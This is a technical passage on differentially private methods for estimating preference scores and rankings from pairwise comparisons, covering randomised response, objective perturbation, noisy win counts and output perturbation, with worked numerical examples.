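At ε = 1, this is 0.731 times the loss for the answer in the report, minus 0.269 times the loss for the opposite answer. The subtraction looks odd, but it makes the flips cancel on average. If the true answer is y, the phone sends y with probability σ(ε) and 1 − y otherwise, so the average of ℓ̂ over the phone's randomness is

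[σ(ε)² − (1 − σ(ε))²] ℓ(y) + [(1 − σ(ε))σ(ε) − σ(ε)(1 − σ(ε))] ℓ(1 − y) = r ℓ(y).

The terms for the wrong answer cancel, leaving the ordinary loss for the true answer multiplied by r. Multiplying by r doesn't move the minimum, so with enough data the fit approaches the true scores. Chowdhury and colleagues note that earlier work on classification with mislabelled data used a similar objective.

The loss is also convex at every ε > 0. The two ordinary losses ℓ(0) and ℓ(1) differ by u, which is linear, so both have curvature σ′(u). The curvature of ℓ̂ is therefore σ(ε)σ′(u) − (1 − σ(ε))σ′(u) = rσ′(u), which is positive whichever answer is reported.

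Xu and colleagues correct the answers instead of the loss. They replace each report with

z = ((e^ε + 1)ỹ − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, a report for the first response becomes z = 1.58 and a report for the second becomes z = −0.58. Neither value is a possible answer, but z is correct on average. A report is for the first response with probability Q = ((e^ε − 1)P + 1)/(e^ε + 1), and substituting Q for ỹ in the formula for z gives an average of exactly P. If the true answer y is fixed, the same calculation gives an average of y.

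The price is a larger variance. Xu and colleagues show that it is

Var(z) = ¼[1/r² − (2P − 1)²],

which splits neatly into two parts:

Var(z) = P(1 − P) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

The first part of the variance comes from the randomness of people's choices, and the second from the privacy noise, which doesn't depend on P. At ε = 1, the privacy noise adds a variance of 0.92 per answer, several times more than the choices can contribute (at most 0.25). Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each answer would also give an unbiased result with the same privacy, but its noise variance is 2/ε², or 2 at ε = 1. For small ε, Laplace noise has about twice the variance of randomised response.

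Using z in place of y in the ordinary loss gives log(1 + e^u) − zu. This turns out to be the corrected loss in another form. Write out ℓ̂ and collect terms:

ℓ̂ = (2σ(ε) − 1) log(1 + e^u) − [σ(ε)ỹ − (1 − σ(ε))(1 − ỹ)] u
= r log(1 + e^u) − [ỹ − 1/(e^ε + 1)] u.

Dividing the last bracket by r gives ((e^ε + 1)ỹ − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is z. So

ℓ̂ = r · [log(1 + e^u) − zu].

The two methods have the same minimum on the same reports. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write the loss in this shifted and scaled form and note its link to the standard way of estimating an average from randomised responses. But the factor r matters if the analyst adds a quadratic penalty. At ε = 0.1, r is 0.05, so a given penalty is 20 times as strong relative to ℓ̂ as relative to the version with z.

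As in an ordinary fit, the scores still need some limit. For two items, the fitted win rate is the average of z, which can exceed 1 by chance. With 50 answers at ε = 1 and a true win rate of 80%, this happens about 9% of the time, and the fitted gap between the two scores is then infinite. The bound B keeps the gap finite, and Xu and colleagues use a penalty instead.

The correction also amplifies any tampering with the reports. Changing one true answer before randomisation moves the average value of z by 1, but changing a report afterwards moves z by 1/r, or 2.16 at ε = 1. If someone changes 50 of 1,000 true answers from B to A, the estimated win rate rises from 80% to 85% on average. Changing 50 reports from B to A instead raises it to about 91%. Zhou and colleagues find the same extra factor of 1/r in their error bounds for models with features. The factor is 20 at ε = 0.1, so a collector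 who wants strong local privacy also has to guard the reports after they leave the phones.

The flipped-answer likelihood is usually more accurate than the corrected loss in large samples. The corrected loss counts every answer equally, even though an answer about a lopsided pair gives less information about the exact gap and carries just as much privacy noise. Suppose there is one unknown weight, and the true gap is 1 in half of the comparisons and 3 in the other half, where the feature difference is three times as large. At ε = 1, the corrected loss needs about 45% more answers to reach the same accuracy as the likelihood. Without privacy, the two methods are identical. An analyst could get some of the benefits of both methods by fitting the corrected loss first and starting the likelihood search from there.

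### One pass through the data

Finding the exact minimum can be slow when there are many answers and features. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also give a method that uses each answer once:

1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Take the next comparison and randomise its answer.
3. Compute the gradient of the corrected loss for that one report, ĝ = r(σ(x·θ) − z)x.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction of −ĝ. If θ leaves the allowed set (entries that sum to zero, length at most B), move it back to the nearest allowed point.
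5. Repeat until the answers run out.

The ordinary gradient for the true answer would be g = (σ(x·θ) − y)x. Since z averages to y over the phone's randomness, ĝ averages to rg. The average step therefore points in the right direction but is r times as long, which a larger step size can correct.

At the true gap of 1.39 from the earlier example, σ is 0.8. A report for A gives ĝ = −0.36 and a report for B gives ĝ = 0.64. Since 64% of reports favour A, these values cancel on average and the estimate stays near the true gap. A naive gradient, σ − ỹ, would be −0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Its average is 0.16, which lowers the estimated gap until it reaches 0.57.

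The proof requires θ to be independent of the coin toss in the current report. That holds on a first pass, because θ depends only on earlier reports. On a second pass, θ already depends on the current report, so the proof no longer applies. However, extra passes over the same reports wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, the final error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Their proof uses step sizes that fall as 1/t at step t. It also requires the comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space. For example, if the two responses in every pair have the same length, no method can learn from the data how much people care about length.

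### People who choose different privacy levels

When people choose their own ε, as in the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the debiased answers all have the right average, but their variances can differ greatly. With a true win rate of 80%, Var(z) is about 25 for someone who chooses ε = 0.2 and 0.22 for someone who chooses ε = 3.

The usual way to combine unbiased measurements is to weight each by one over its variance. Here the exact variance depends on P, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. Xu and colleagues drop the smaller term, (2P − 1)², and weight person l by

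w_l = r_l² / Σ r_j², where r_l = (e^(ε_l) − 1)/(e^(ε_l) + 1).

They justify this by noting that the term they keep is about 19 times the one they drop when ε = 1 and P = 0.75. The approximation is least accurate when most people choose a large ε and agree with each other, but the variances are small in that case.

The weights make a large difference in practice. Suppose 500 people choose ε = 0.2, another 500 choose ε = 3, and each answers one question about A and B. These are the standard errors of the estimated win rate:

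| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all 1,000 | 0.112 |
| Only the 500 with ε = 3 | 0.021 |
| Xu and colleagues' weights | 0.021 |

With equal weights, including the more private half makes the estimate five times worse than leaving them out. The proposed weights avoid this by giving that half only 1.2% of the total weight.

That is harmless if everyone's choices follow the same scores, as the model assumes, but it could be a serious problem if people who want more privacy also have different preferences. If A's win rate is 60% among the 500 cautious people and 80% among the others, the population average is 70%, but the weighted estimate will be close to 80%. A survey on a stigmatised opinion could easily have this pattern, since people who hold the opinion have the most reason to ask for a small ε.

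### Why the correction is less tidy in other models

Xu and colleagues also apply their method to models that replace σ with another curve F. The best known is the Thurstone model, where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss for a debiased answer is then −z log F(u) − (1 − z) log F(−u). Its curvature is

z A(u) + (1 − z) A(−u), where A is the curvature of −log F.

In these models A is positive, so real answers, with z equal to 0 or 1, always give a convex loss. But a debiased answer is always below 0 or above 1, which makes one of the curvature's two terms, zA(u) and (1 − z)A(−u), negative. The Bradley-Terry loss stays convex because A(u) = A(−u) = σ′(u), so the curvature is σ′(u) for any z. For the normal curve, A lacks this symmetry. At u = 1.5, A(u) is about 0.23 and A(−u) about 0.85. At ε = 1, a report favouring the higher-scoring item has z = 1.58, which gives a curvature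 of 1.58 × 0.23 − 0.58 × 0.85, or about −0.14. Swapping the two items' names gives the same curvature, with u = −1.5 and z = −0.58.

One such report doesn't ruin the fit, because others compensate for it. Xu and colleagues prove that the average loss is strictly convex. They also show that, near the true scores, the probability that the total loss is non-convex falls exponentially as the number of people, the number of items, the share of pairs compared or the average of r_l² grows. Non-convexity is therefore most likely in small surveys with strong privacy. The one-pass method relies only on the average gradient. Chowdhury and colleagues extend its guarantee to the Thurstone model.

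### A thousand answers about two items

Suppose 1,000 people compare A and B once each, A's true win rate is 80%, and every phone uses ε = 1. Typically, about 639 reports favour A. The corrected estimate of the win rate is (0.639 − 0.269)/0.462 = 0.80. All three repairs give this number because there is only one gap to fit.

The variance of z is 0.16 + 0.92 = 1.08, so the standard error of the estimate is √(1.08/1,000) ≈ 0.033. Without privacy it would be √(0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.013.

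| | Estimated score gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, ordinary fit | 1.39 | 1.23 to 1.54 |
| Randomised answers, naive fit | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| Randomised answers, corrected fit | 1.39 | 0.98 to 1.79 |

The naive fit has the narrowest interval, but it lies far from the true gap. An analyst who didn't know about the randomisation would see nothing wrong. Intervals for many items at once are harder to construct. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) develops them for scores and ranks under comparison-level privacy.

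To match the accuracy of 1,000 true answers, the survey would need about 6,750 randomised ones. The r² rule gives about 4,700, which is right for evenly matched items. This survey needs more because people mostly agree. Their true answers would have given a precise estimate, and the phones add the same amount of noise whether people agree or not.

With fewer than about 33 answers, correcting the bias increases the mean squared error. The naive win rate has a bias of 0.16, but its variance is 0.23/N, compared with 1.08/N for the corrected win rate, where N is the number of answers.

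## Adding noise to the objective before fitting

A survey office that holds the true answers can leave them as they are and add noise once, to the loss that the fit minimises. It publishes the scores θ̃ that minimise

L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖² + w·θ,

where L is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, γ > 0 sets the strength of a quadratic penalty, and w is a vector of random numbers, one for each item. The office draws w once and never reveals it. If w_i is positive, a high score for item i costs more, so its fitted score tends to fall. If w_i is negative, the score tends to rise. The penalty pulls all the scores towards zero.

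Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed this method, called objective perturbation, in 2008 for logistic regression, the standard model for predicting a yes-or-no answer from features. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) extended it to other convex losses and corrected an error in the original argument. The Bradley-Terry model with features is a logistic regression on the feature differences x, so the method applies directly to preferences. *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) introduced a version with Gaussian noise and allowed hard limits on θ. Cai and colleagues use the method to rank a fixed list of items, with independent Laplace noise for each item.

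### From the noise to the scores

At the minimum, the gradient of the perturbed loss is zero, so

∇L(θ̃) + γθ̃ = −w.

We write h(θ̃) for the left side. The penalty makes the perturbed loss curve upwards in every direction, so each w leads to exactly one θ̃. Conversely, exactly one noise vector, w = −h(t), produces any given vector of scores t. Any scores could therefore have come from any dataset, and an observer can only compare how probable the scores are under each dataset.

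The density of the published scores follows from the usual rule for a change of variables:

density of θ̃ at t = (density of w at −h(t)) × det(H(t) + γI),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L and I is the identity matrix. The determinant accounts for stretching. Where the loss curves sharply, a wide range of noise values lands in a narrow range of scores, which makes those scores more probable.

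For two neighbouring datasets, the ratio of the output densities at t is a ratio of noise densities times a ratio of determinants. Cai and colleagues bound the two ratios separately. (The density formula in their proof has the determinant upside down, but this doesn't affect the result, because their bound holds in both directions.)

### When only the answers are private

Suppose the two datasets differ in one flipped answer about items i and j. The gradient is predicted wins minus actual wins, so the flip changes two coordinates of h by 1 each, whatever t is. If the entries of w are independent Laplace variables with scale b, the noise ratio is at most e^(2/b), as in the Laplace mechanism. Setting b = 2/ε makes this bound e^ε.

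That uses the whole privacy budget, so the determinants must add nothing to the privacy loss. Each comparison of i and j contributes σ(θ_i − θ_j)σ(θ_j − θ_i) to the curvature, whichever item won, so flipping an answer leaves H unchanged and the determinants cancel. The fit is therefore ε-private with scale 2/ε and any γ > 0.

Rewriting the loss gives an even shorter proof. Since −log σ(θ_i − θ_j) = log(e^(θ_i) + e^(θ_j)) − θ_i,

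L(θ) = Σ N_ij log(e^(θ_i) + e^(θ_j)) − Σ W_i θ_i,

where the first sum runs over pairs i < j and W_i is the total number of wins for item i. Adding w·θ simply replaces W_i with W_i − w_i. Flipping an answer changes the win totals by 2 in the ℓ₁ norm, so this is the Laplace mechanism applied to the totals. If the numbers N_ij are public, the rest of the fit is post-processing.

Under label privacy, then, adding noise to the objective is the same as adding noise to the win totals and fitting the scores with a penalty. The published scores satisfy

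(predicted wins of i) + γθ̃_i = W_i − w_i.

If people compare every pair equally often, the item with the higher score always has the larger left side, so the scores are in the same order as the noisy totals. The penalty then changes the gaps between scores but not their order.

Laplace noise suits a fixed list because flipping an answer changes only two coordinates, however long the list is. Chaudhuri and colleagues use noise whose density depends on the Euclidean length of w, so the noise on each coordinate grows with the number of coordinates. With 300 items, ε = 1 and only the answers private, their noise would have a standard deviation of about 24 per item, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise.

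### One draw of noise for three items

In the earlier example, the 17 answers about A, B and C gave win totals of 8, 6 and 3. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 2. If the office draws w = (2.1, −1.5, 0.9), subtracting it from the win totals gives noisy totals of 5.9, 7.5 and 2.1. These add up to 15.5 instead of 17, which only shifts all the scores by the same amount. After recentring, the scores are as follows.

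| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no noise | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| γ = 1, no noise | 0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| γ = 1, with this w | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| γ = 5, no noise | 0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| γ = 5, with this w | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.32 |

The penalty alone brings the scores closer together and keeps A first. The noise then lowers A's score and raises B's enough to put B first. A stronger penalty shrinks the effect of the noise along with the true differences, so it doesn't restore the order here.

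Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A shows exactly when the two swap places. B overtakes A if

w_A − w_B > 2 + σ(θ̃_B − θ̃_C).

The 2 is A's lead in wins. The other term appears because B was in one more comparison than A, so B needs slightly more wins for the same score. In this draw the left side is 3.6 and the right side is about 2.7. With noise of scale 2, a swap happens in a little over one in five draws.

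A larger survey makes such swaps rarer and the scores themselves more stable. For small w, the noise shifts the scores by roughly −(H + γI)^(−1)w. More comparisons increase the loss's curvature, H, so the same noise moves the scores less.

The penalty also keeps fitted scores finite in small surveys, where noise can push C's total below zero after recentring. No finite score gives a negative expected number of wins, so without a penalty C's fitted score would decrease without bound.

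### When the pair is private too

Under comparison-level privacy, replacing a comparison can change the counts N_ij, which also enter the loss and are not protected by noise on the win totals. The proof must therefore account for the determinants, and the penalty must be large enough to control them.

Cai and colleagues allow any suitable curve F in place of σ and describe it with two constants. The first, κ₁, is an upper bound on F′/(F(1 − F)), which limits how much one comparison can contribute to the gradient. For the logistic curve, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so κ₁ = 1. The second, κ₂, bounds the curvature of −log F. For the logistic curve, this curvature is σ′, which is at most 1/4.

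Their general result is that a Laplace scale of 8κ₁/ε and a penalty of 4κ₂/ε give ε-privacy. The proof for the logistic curve has two steps:

1. **The noise.** Replacing a comparison changes the gradient by at most 4 in the ℓ₁ norm, so with b = 8/ε the noise ratio is at most e^(4/b) = e^(ε/2).
2. **The determinants.** Removing the old comparison takes curvature away and can only lower the determinant. Adding the new one adds a matrix c·uuᵀ, where c ≤ 1/4 and u has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. This multiplies the determinant by 1 + c·uᵀM^(−1)u, where M is the matrix before the addition. Every eigenvalue of M is at least γ and u has squared length 2, so the factor is at most 1 + 1/(2γ). With γ = 1/ε, that is 1 + ε/2, which is at most e^(ε/2).

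Multiplying the two bounds gives e^ε, and swapping the datasets gives the other direction.

The published definition of κ₂ also requires the curvature to stay above 1/κ₂ for all gaps up to 4, which the accuracy analysis needs. For the logistic curve, κ₂ must therefore exceed 56 and the penalty must exceed 226/ε. But the privacy proof uses only the upper bound of 1/4 on the curvature, so a penalty of 1/ε is enough for privacy.

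Splitting the budget in half is convenient but wasteful. The proof only needs

4/b + log(1 + 1/(2γ)) ≤ ε.

At ε = 1, the standard choice is b = 8 with γ = 1, but the same penalty allows b = 6.7, and a penalty of 10 allows b = 4.2. Chaudhuri and colleagues' algorithm already subtracts the privacy loss due to the determinants first and allots the rest of the budget to the noise. It splits the budget evenly only if the existing penalty is too weak. This approach could nearly halve the noise in the large problems that Cai and colleagues study, where their accuracy theorem already requires a penalty that grows with the number of items.

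For the 17 answers, hiding the pair makes the ranking of A and B nearly random. At b = 8, B overtakes A in about 42% of draws.

The two constants also explain why other preference models are harder. In the Thurstone model, where F is the normal distribution function, F′/(F(1 − F)) grows without limit as the gap widens. A single upset can therefore move the gradient by any amount, and no finite κ₁ exists unless the analyst limits the gap. The curvature also depends on who won, so the determinants don't cancel even when the only change is that one answer flips.

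### Features and Gaussian noise

When rewards are built from features, the loss depends on the answers only through s = Σ yx, the sum of the feature differences over the comparisons that the first response won. Flipping one answer changes s by x, which has length at most 2G but can be nonzero in all d coordinates. Gaussian noise therefore suits this case better than Laplace noise.

For label privacy, Chowdhury and colleagues give every coordinate of w a standard deviation of

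G√(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε.

The proof follows the same route. The determinants cancel, and for Gaussian noise with standard deviation ς, the logarithm of the noise ratio is at most

(2|w·x| + ‖x‖²)/(2ς²).

The product w·x is normal with standard deviation ς‖x‖, so |w·x| is at most ς‖x‖√(2 log(2/δ)) except with probability δ. Since ‖x‖ ≤ 2G, this bound is at most ε for the value of ς above.

Their proof works for any penalty above zero, with no minimum that depends on ε. They still require θ to sum to zero and have length at most B. A hard constraint on length breaks the one-to-one link between noise and scores, because many values of w can lead to the same point on the boundary. To handle this, they use a limit theorem by Kifer and colleagues. They replace the hard constraint with a series of smooth penalties that approach it, show that each version is private, and conclude that the constrained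 version is private too.

For label privacy, the shortcut from the fixed-list case makes most of this unnecessary. The perturbed loss depends on the answers only through s − w, which is the output of the Gaussian mechanism applied to s. Applying the penalty and the limits on θ is then post-processing, so the analyst can set the noise with the exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism.

To protect a whole record, Kifer and colleagues consider datasets that differ by the presence of one record. That record adds a gradient of length at most 2G and curvature of at most ¼ × (2G)² = G². Their result then requires a penalty of at least 2G²/ε and uses the same noise formula with 2G in place of G.

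Their proof for Gaussian noise has a gap. Chowdhury and colleagues noticed it, and *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (Redberg, Koskela and Wang, 2024) examines it in detail. The proof treats the change in the gradient from removing a record as independent of the noise w, but that change is (σ(x·θ̃) − y)x, and θ̃ depends on w. The problem doesn't arise for label privacy, because flipping an answer changes the gradient by x or −x whatever the noise is. It doesn't affect the Laplace proof either, because that proof bounds the change at every possible t.

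The result still holds for whole records because of the model's structure. The change always points along x and is never longer than x, so its dot product with w is at most |w·x|, and x doesn't depend on the noise. For a general convex loss, the direction of the change could also depend on w. The bound would then involve the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with √d.

Redberg and colleagues use this structure to calculate the privacy loss (the logarithm of the density ratio) more tightly. Let g be the largest gradient of one record, β its largest curvature and ς the standard deviation of the noise. For γ > β, they bound the privacy loss by

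−log(1 − β/γ) + g²/(2ς²) + |Z|, where Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation g/ς.

The first term accounts for the determinants and goes to zero as the penalty grows. The rest is the privacy loss of the ordinary Gaussian mechanism, with |Z| in place of Z. The table shows the effect on the noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with features of length up to ½.

| Protected unit | Method | Standard deviation of each entry of w |
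|---|---|---|
| Answer | Chowdhury and colleagues' formula | 5.0 |
| Answer | Exact Gaussian formula applied to s | 3.7 |
| Presence of a record | Kifer and colleagues' formula | 10.1 |
| Presence of a record, γ = 5 | Redberg and colleagues' bound | 4.1 |

The newer bound cuts the noise for records by more than half, and little room remains for improvement. Redberg and colleagues show that the Gaussian mechanism is a special case of objective perturbation, with a loss that is linear in θ. A guarantee that covers linear losses therefore can't use less noise than the Gaussian mechanism, which needs 3.7 here. The rows for answers and records aren't directly comparable, because replacing one record with another counts as a removal and an addition, which doubles ε.

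### All of one person's comparisons

As with records, a fit that is (ε/k)-private for a single comparison is ε-private for a person who made k comparisons. Replacing ε with ε/k in the comparison-level result gives a Laplace scale of 8k/ε and, for the logistic curve, a penalty of k/ε. Cai and colleagues give the same noise scale with a penalty of 8kκ₂/ε, twice the penalty required by this argument.

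The noise grows with k, but so do the win totals. If everyone answers twice as many questions, each item gets about twice as many wins and twice as much noise, so the ratio of privacy noise to wins stays about the same. The extra answers still reduce the ordinary uncertainty from people's varying choices, but the office needs more people to reduce the privacy noise relative to the totals.

The office also needs to limit k. If most people answer 5 questions and one person answers 100, the office must scale the noise for 100 answers to protect everyone. Discarding most of that person's answers is usually better.

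Public pairs again allow much less noise. Suppose each student compares all six pairs of the four immigration statements. A student who ranks them consistently gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and a student with the opposite views gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The totals differ by 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, and no other change of answers produces a larger difference. If only the answers are private, a noise scale of 8/ε therefore protects all of a student's answers, whereas the general formula for private pairs gives 48/ε. With features, k flipped answers can change s by up to 2Gk, so the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise also grows in proportion to k.

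### Solvers that stop early

The density formula describes the exact minimiser, but a computer returns an approximation. In an extreme case, a solver that starts from the ordinary fit and stops almost immediately returns scores very close to those the noise should have hidden.

Chowdhury and colleagues state their guarantee only for the exact minimiser and suggest adding more noise to an approximate one. For label privacy, the office can avoid this extra noise by giving the solver only the noisy sum s − w (or the noisy win totals). The solver's output is then post-processing, even if it stops early. This holds only if the raw answers aren't used for anything else, such as setting the starting point or determining when to stop.

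This shortcut isn't available when the pairs or features are private, because the solver needs them to compute the loss. Redberg and colleagues build on a repair that Iyengar and colleagues proposed in 2019, called approximate minima perturbation:

1. Draw w and form the perturbed loss as usual.
2. Run any solver until the length of the gradient is at most a chosen tolerance τ.
3. Add a little Gaussian noise to the resulting scores and publish them.

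The perturbed loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, so a point with a gradient of length τ lies within τ/γ of the exact minimiser. The solver's error can therefore differ between two datasets by at most 2τ/γ. Redberg and colleagues treat the output as the sum of the exact minimiser, which w protects, and the solver's error, which the final noise protects. Composing these two private releases gives the total privacy loss.

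The extra privacy loss can be tiny in a small problem. With γ = 1, a tolerance of one millionth and final noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the second release adds only about 0.01 to ε (with its own δ of 0.00001). Fitting a larger model may have to stop at a looser tolerance, which then requires more noise at the end.

Redberg and colleagues also extend the method to losses with unbounded gradients by clipping, which shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a set length. When the loss depends on θ only through x·θ, the clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss, so the privacy proof still holds. This covers the Thurstone model, but clipping gives less weight to surprising answers.

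Objective perturbation also lets the analyst try many solvers and learning rates without using more of the privacy budget, as long as the final scores meet the tolerance. With noisy gradient descent, each setting tried on the private data uses more of the budget. Redberg and colleagues compared the two methods at ε = 0.1 on Adult, a standard classification dataset. Objective perturbation classified 81.4% of test cases correctly. Noisy gradient descent reached 78.3% when tuning counted against the privacy budget and 81.6% when it didn't. With objective perturbation, the analyst must still fix γ and the size of the noise without looking at the data.

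The privacy proof fails if the loss isn't convex, whichever solver is used. Several score vectors may then satisfy "gradient = −w", and the one the solver finds can depend on the private data. The determinant can also be close to zero under one dataset but not under its neighbour, so the ratio has no useful bound. The proof therefore doesn't cover reward models in which a developer trains the whole neural network. If the earlier layers were trained without the private comparisons, a developer can still freeze them and fit only the last layer, which restores the convex loss with features. Training all the layers requires adding the noise elsewhere, usually to the gradients.

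## Adding noise to win counts, gradients or the final scores

A survey office that only wants a ranking can get one without fitting a model. It counts each item's wins, adds independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each total and sorts the items by their noisy totals. Cai and colleagues analyse this method alongside their noisy objective. Replacing one comparison changes the totals by at most 2 in the ℓ₁ norm, so the Laplace mechanism makes the noisy totals, and any ranking based on them, ε-private.

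The method ranks items by their chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this ranking matches the order of the scores, but the chance is also defined when no scores fit the data. With a rock-paper-scissors preference, for example, all three items tie.

If item A leads item B by g wins and the noise has scale b, the noise puts B ahead with probability

½ e^(−g/b) (1 + g/(2b)).

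In the earlier example with 17 answers, A has 8 wins and B has 6. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 2, and B overtakes A in 28% of draws. If A led by 7 wins, it would stay ahead in about 96% of draws. This noise already hides which pair someone compared. Hiding the pair with the noisy objective required noise of scale 8, and B then overtook A in about 42% of draws.

Win counts ignore which opponents an item faced and how often it was compared. An item that wins 12 of 30 comparisons ranks above one that wins 8 of 10. Cai and colleagues avoid systematic unevenness by assuming that every pair has the same chance q of a comparison, but the number of comparisons per item still varies by chance. With 300 items and q = 0.25, an item has about 75 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 7.5. For an average item, that variation alone moves the win total by about 3.7, which is more than the privacy noise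 at ε = 1 (a standard deviation of 2.8). Dividing wins by comparisons would help, but if the pairs are private, the number of comparisons needs noise too.

*Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ouyang et al., 2025) estimates Bradley-Terry scores from win counts with added Laplace noise and proves that the estimates approach the true scores as the amount of data grows.

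### All of one person's wins

If a person gives k answers and the office wants to protect all of them, the noise needs a scale of 2k/ε. Replacing one answer changes the totals by at most 2, so replacing all k changes them by at most 2k. The change is exactly 2k when the person chooses A over B k times in one dataset and B over A k times in the other.

In their September 2025 text, Cai and colleagues use Laplace noise with scale k/ε because one person can change each total by at most k. That bound is correct, but the Laplace mechanism's guarantee depends on the sum of the changes over all items, so the proven guarantee at this scale is 2ε.

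Noise of scale 5 can fail to provide ε = 1 for a person with five answers, even if the office publishes only the winner. Suppose there are two items, and A leads B by 5 among everyone else. If this person always chooses B, the totals are tied before noise is added, and B comes first with probability 50%. If the person always chooses A, A leads by 10, and B comes first with probability 13.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.7, but ε = 1 allows at most 2.7.

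Doubling the noise fixes the problem and changes the errors only by a constant factor, so they shrink at the same rates as before. Anyone who implements the method from the January 2026 journal version should check its noise scale against 2k/ε.

A fixed questionnaire can need less noise, as with the four immigration statements. In another survey that Cai and colleagues analyse, students compare all 15 pairs of six universities. If everyone answers every question, the largest possible change is 18 rather than 30, and again comes from reversing a consistent ranking. A noise scale of 15/ε is still slightly too small and gives a guarantee of 1.2ε.

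### Counting wins pair by pair

Instead of one total per item, the office can publish a noisy count of how often i beat j for every ordered pair (i, j). Replacing a comparison lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so Laplace noise of scale 2/ε is again enough. The table lets analysts look for circular preferences or fit another model, but totals computed from it are much noisier. With 300 items, each total is the sum of 299 noisy entries, and at ε = 1 its noise has a standard deviation of about 49, compared with 2.8 when the noise is added directly to the total.

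Person-level privacy requires much more noise in a full table, because a person who ranks m items contributes to all m(m−1)/2 pairs. *Differentially Private Rank Aggregation*, by Hay, Elagina and Miklau, reduces the noise by comparing fewer pairs. It uses quicksort, which repeatedly picks an item at random and divides the others into those that belong above it and those that belong below. To compare two items, the method takes the number of people who prefer one minus the number who prefer the other, and adds Laplace noise. Adding or removing one person changes this margin by 1. The method divides ε equally over (m−1) log m comparisons and orders any remaining items at random. For 100 items, that means several hundred comparisons instead of 4,950.

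They also add noise to Borda scores, which count the items each person places above a given item. One person contributes m(m−1)/2 points in all, so the noise has scale m(m−1)/(2ε).

Whether Borda or quicksort is better depends on the number of people. Suppose 500 people all rank 100 items in the same order, and ε = 1. Neighbouring items differ by 500 points in their Borda scores, far less than the noise scale of 4,950, but the best and worst items differ by 49,500. Borda can therefore separate the top from the bottom, but it scrambles neighbours. In quicksort, every margin is 500 and the noise scale is also several hundred, so even the best and worst items can end up in the wrong order. With 50,000 people, quicksort's margins are far larger than the noise, while Borda still has a little more trouble with neighbours. Hay and colleagues likewise find that quicksort can do worse when there are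 few rankers. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) gives newer algorithms for combining full rankings that add less error.

### Publishing only the top items

An office may need only the best t items, in no particular order. Papers call this top-k selection, but here k is the number of comparisons per person. The older approach, peeling, picks one noisy winner, removes it and repeats, dividing the privacy budget among the t rounds. Qiao, Su and Zhang (2021), in *Oneshot Differentially Private Top-k Selection*, add noise to every count once and publish the set of t items with the highest noisy counts.

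The method adds Laplace noise to the counts and selects the t items with the highest noisy counts. If any single count can change by at most s between neighbouring datasets, noise of scale b = 2ts/ε gives ε-privacy. Suppose that a set of t items is selected under one dataset. Under a neighbouring dataset, the count of each selected item could fall by up to s, and the count of each other item could rise by up to s. Raising the noise on each selected item by 2s therefore keeps the set on top. Each shift of 2s changes the Laplace density by a factor of at most e^(2s/b), so all t shifts together change it by a factor of at most e^(2ts/b) = e^ε.

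Selecting only the top few items can require less noise than publishing every win total when one person can change many totals. If people rank 100 films, replacing one person's ranking can change a single film's win total by up to 99 and all the totals together by up to 5,000. Publishing every total requires noise of scale 5,000/ε, while selecting the top five requires noise of scale 990/ε.

The main result of Qiao and colleagues allows a small δ and uses noise of scale 8s√(t log(m/δ))/ε, for ε up to 0.2. The noise grows with √t instead of t, but the constant is large. With 10,000 items and δ = 0.00001, this scale is smaller than 2ts/ε only if t is above about 330. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) removes the dependence on the number of items and, for small ε and long lists, roughly halves the leading constant.

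One-shot selection has little benefit under comparison-level privacy. A single comparison changes only two win totals, so noise of scale 2/ε already protects the whole list.

### Noise on the fitted scores

Output perturbation fits the scores as usual, then adds noise before publishing them. The noise must be scaled to the largest change that one comparison can cause in the fitted scores. This change is infinite without a penalty or a bound on the scores, but a quadratic penalty of strength γ limits it.

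Let θ̂ and θ̂′ be the penalised fits to two neighbouring datasets, and let h be the gradient of the first dataset's penalised loss. Then h(θ̂) = 0. At θ̂′ the second dataset's gradient is zero, so h(θ̂′) equals the difference between the two gradients there. Call it v. The penalised loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, so

γ‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖² ≤ (h(θ̂′) − h(θ̂))·(θ̂′ − θ̂) = v·(θ̂′ − θ̂) ≤ ‖v‖ ‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖,

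and dividing by γ‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ gives

‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ ≤ ‖v‖/γ.

Flipping an answer changes two coordinates of the gradient by 1 each, so the scores move by at most √2/γ. Replacing a comparison removes one gradient and adds another, each of length at most √2, so the scores move by at most 2√2/γ. For rewards built from features of length up to G, these limits become 2G/γ for a flipped answer and 4G/γ for a replaced comparison.

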